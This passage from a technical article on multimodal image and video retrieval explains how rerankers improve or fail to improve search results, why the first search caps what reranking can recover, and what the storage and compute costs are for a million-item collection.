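| Embedder, 2 billion parameters | 74.8 | 53.6 | 79.2 |
| The same, with the 2-billion reranker | 74.0 | 53.2 | 83.2 |
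| The same, with the 8-billion reranker | 78.2 | 61.0 | 85.8 |
| Embedder, 8 billion parameters | 80.2 | 57.7 | 82.4 |

They write that their rerankers consistently improve on the embedder, but the smaller reranker slightly lowered the scores for images and videos. For images, the larger embedder alone scored higher than the larger reranker, which reranked candidates from the smaller embedder.

Halbe and colleagues' reranker helped more. Reordering the first 50 videos raised R@1 from 46.8 to 52.4 per cent on MSR-VTT, from 46.6 to 58.8 on DiDeMo and from 49.8 to 57.8 on MSVD. They trained it on a mix of random wrong candidates and similar ones from earlier searches. A version trained only on random ones did better on MSR-VTT, at 55.3 per cent. Some of the similar candidates may also have fit the caption, since the researchers warn that these can partly match it.

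Reranking can make results worse if the model hasn't been suitably trained for it. *Reason to Contrast* (2026) found that a multimodal reranker without such training lowered scores on two tests of finding moments in videos by 14.5 and 8.8 per cent, probably because it was poor at handling several videos at once. Rerankers trained for the task improved the results.

### What the first search misses stays missing

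A reranker only receives the candidates on the shortlist, so it cannot return any other item. With K candidates, its R@1 can never exceed the R@K of the first search. Tzachor and colleagues varied K on MSR-VTT, with these results in per cent:

| Candidates reordered | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 56.2 | 77.4 | 83.8 |
| 20 | 55.3 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

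Reordering five candidates doesn't change R@5, because the same five videos stay in the top five. When the right video was among them, the reranker put it first 74 per cent of the time. With ten candidates, this fell to 67 per cent. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right item, but it also contains more wrong items that the reranker may rank above it.

*Search over the Visual World* (2026) found the same limit when reranking 50 candidates per query on MSVD. R@50 was 96.4 per cent with every reranker, while the best one raised R@10 from 75.7 to 89.2 per cent. No reranker raised R@1 by as much as three points, and some lowered it.

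The limit matters more for queries about details than these benchmarks suggest. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of a dog and a sofa, and only one shows the requested arrangement. If the first search finds all 1,000 but orders them at random, a shortlist of 100 contains the right one 10 per cent of the time. The odds can be worse for queries with negation, because the first search may rank the pictures they exclude above those that match.

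*Learning from Failures* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to check whether any candidate on the shortlist fits. If none does, the model identifies the details they lack and writes a new query that emphasizes them for a second search. This search can find new items, but it still depends on an embedder that responds to those details.

### From better candidates to better answers

Systems that answer questions from retrieved images can use a reranker to choose which evidence the answering model receives. *Pix2Evidence* (2026), for example, uses Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B without further training. In Xu and colleagues' tests, EchoSight's reranker more than doubled the system's share of correct answers on Encyclopedic-VQA, but raised it by only 3.6 points on InfoSeek.

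Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the relevance model from their earlier work as a reranker. They first tested how well CLIP's similarity and the relevance model's score separate true from false statements about 2,000 images. With the best threshold, CLIP's similarity was right about 65 per cent of the time and the relevance model about 88 per cent.

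When the relevance model reordered CLIP's first 20 images, the average relevance of the selected images rose by about 85 per cent, and the search took 1.55 times as long. With ten images, relevance rose by 71 per cent and the search took 1.27 times as long. The measured quality of the final answers also rose with all five answering systems, but half of that measure is the relevance model's own score, so it is weaker evidence of correct answers than EchoSight's results.

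### The cost for a million items

These methods differ most in cost when the collection is large. The table assumes a million items, two bytes per stored number and a query of ten words, except that the dense maps always use 30 rows:

| Method | Stored vectors | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| One vector of 1,024 numbers | 2 GB | 1 model run, 1 billion multiplications |
| Late interaction, 256 vectors of 128 numbers | 66 GB | 1 model run, 330 billion multiplications |
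| Dense maps, 197 vectors of 512 numbers | 202 GB | 1 model run, 3 trillion multiplications, a million runs of the small scoring network |
| One vector, then a reranker for 100 items | 2 GB | 101 model runs, 1 billion multiplications |
| Reranker for every item | none | 1 million model runs |

Tzachor and colleagues' reranker took 121 milliseconds per video on one graphics processor. At that speed, five candidates take 0.6 seconds, 100 take 12 seconds and a million take about 34 hours. More processors or a smaller model can shorten these times. The reranker in *SieveVL* (2026) has 0.87 billion parameters and runs about one and a half times as fast as models with two billion. Late interaction and dense maps can also be limited to a shortlist, but then, as with a reranker, they can't recover items that the first search missed.

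Compression further reduces the storage that single vectors need. Qwen3-VL-Embedding's training also applies the loss to shortened and rounded versions of each vector. Cutting the vectors from 1,024 to 512 numbers halved the storage and lowered accuracy in a text search by only 1.4 per cent. Rounding each number to one byte barely affected accuracy, but rounding to a single bit lowered it severely. However, Li and colleagues measured this on ordinary searches. The part of a vector that encodes which side an object is on can be very small, so compression might remove it without lowering these scores.
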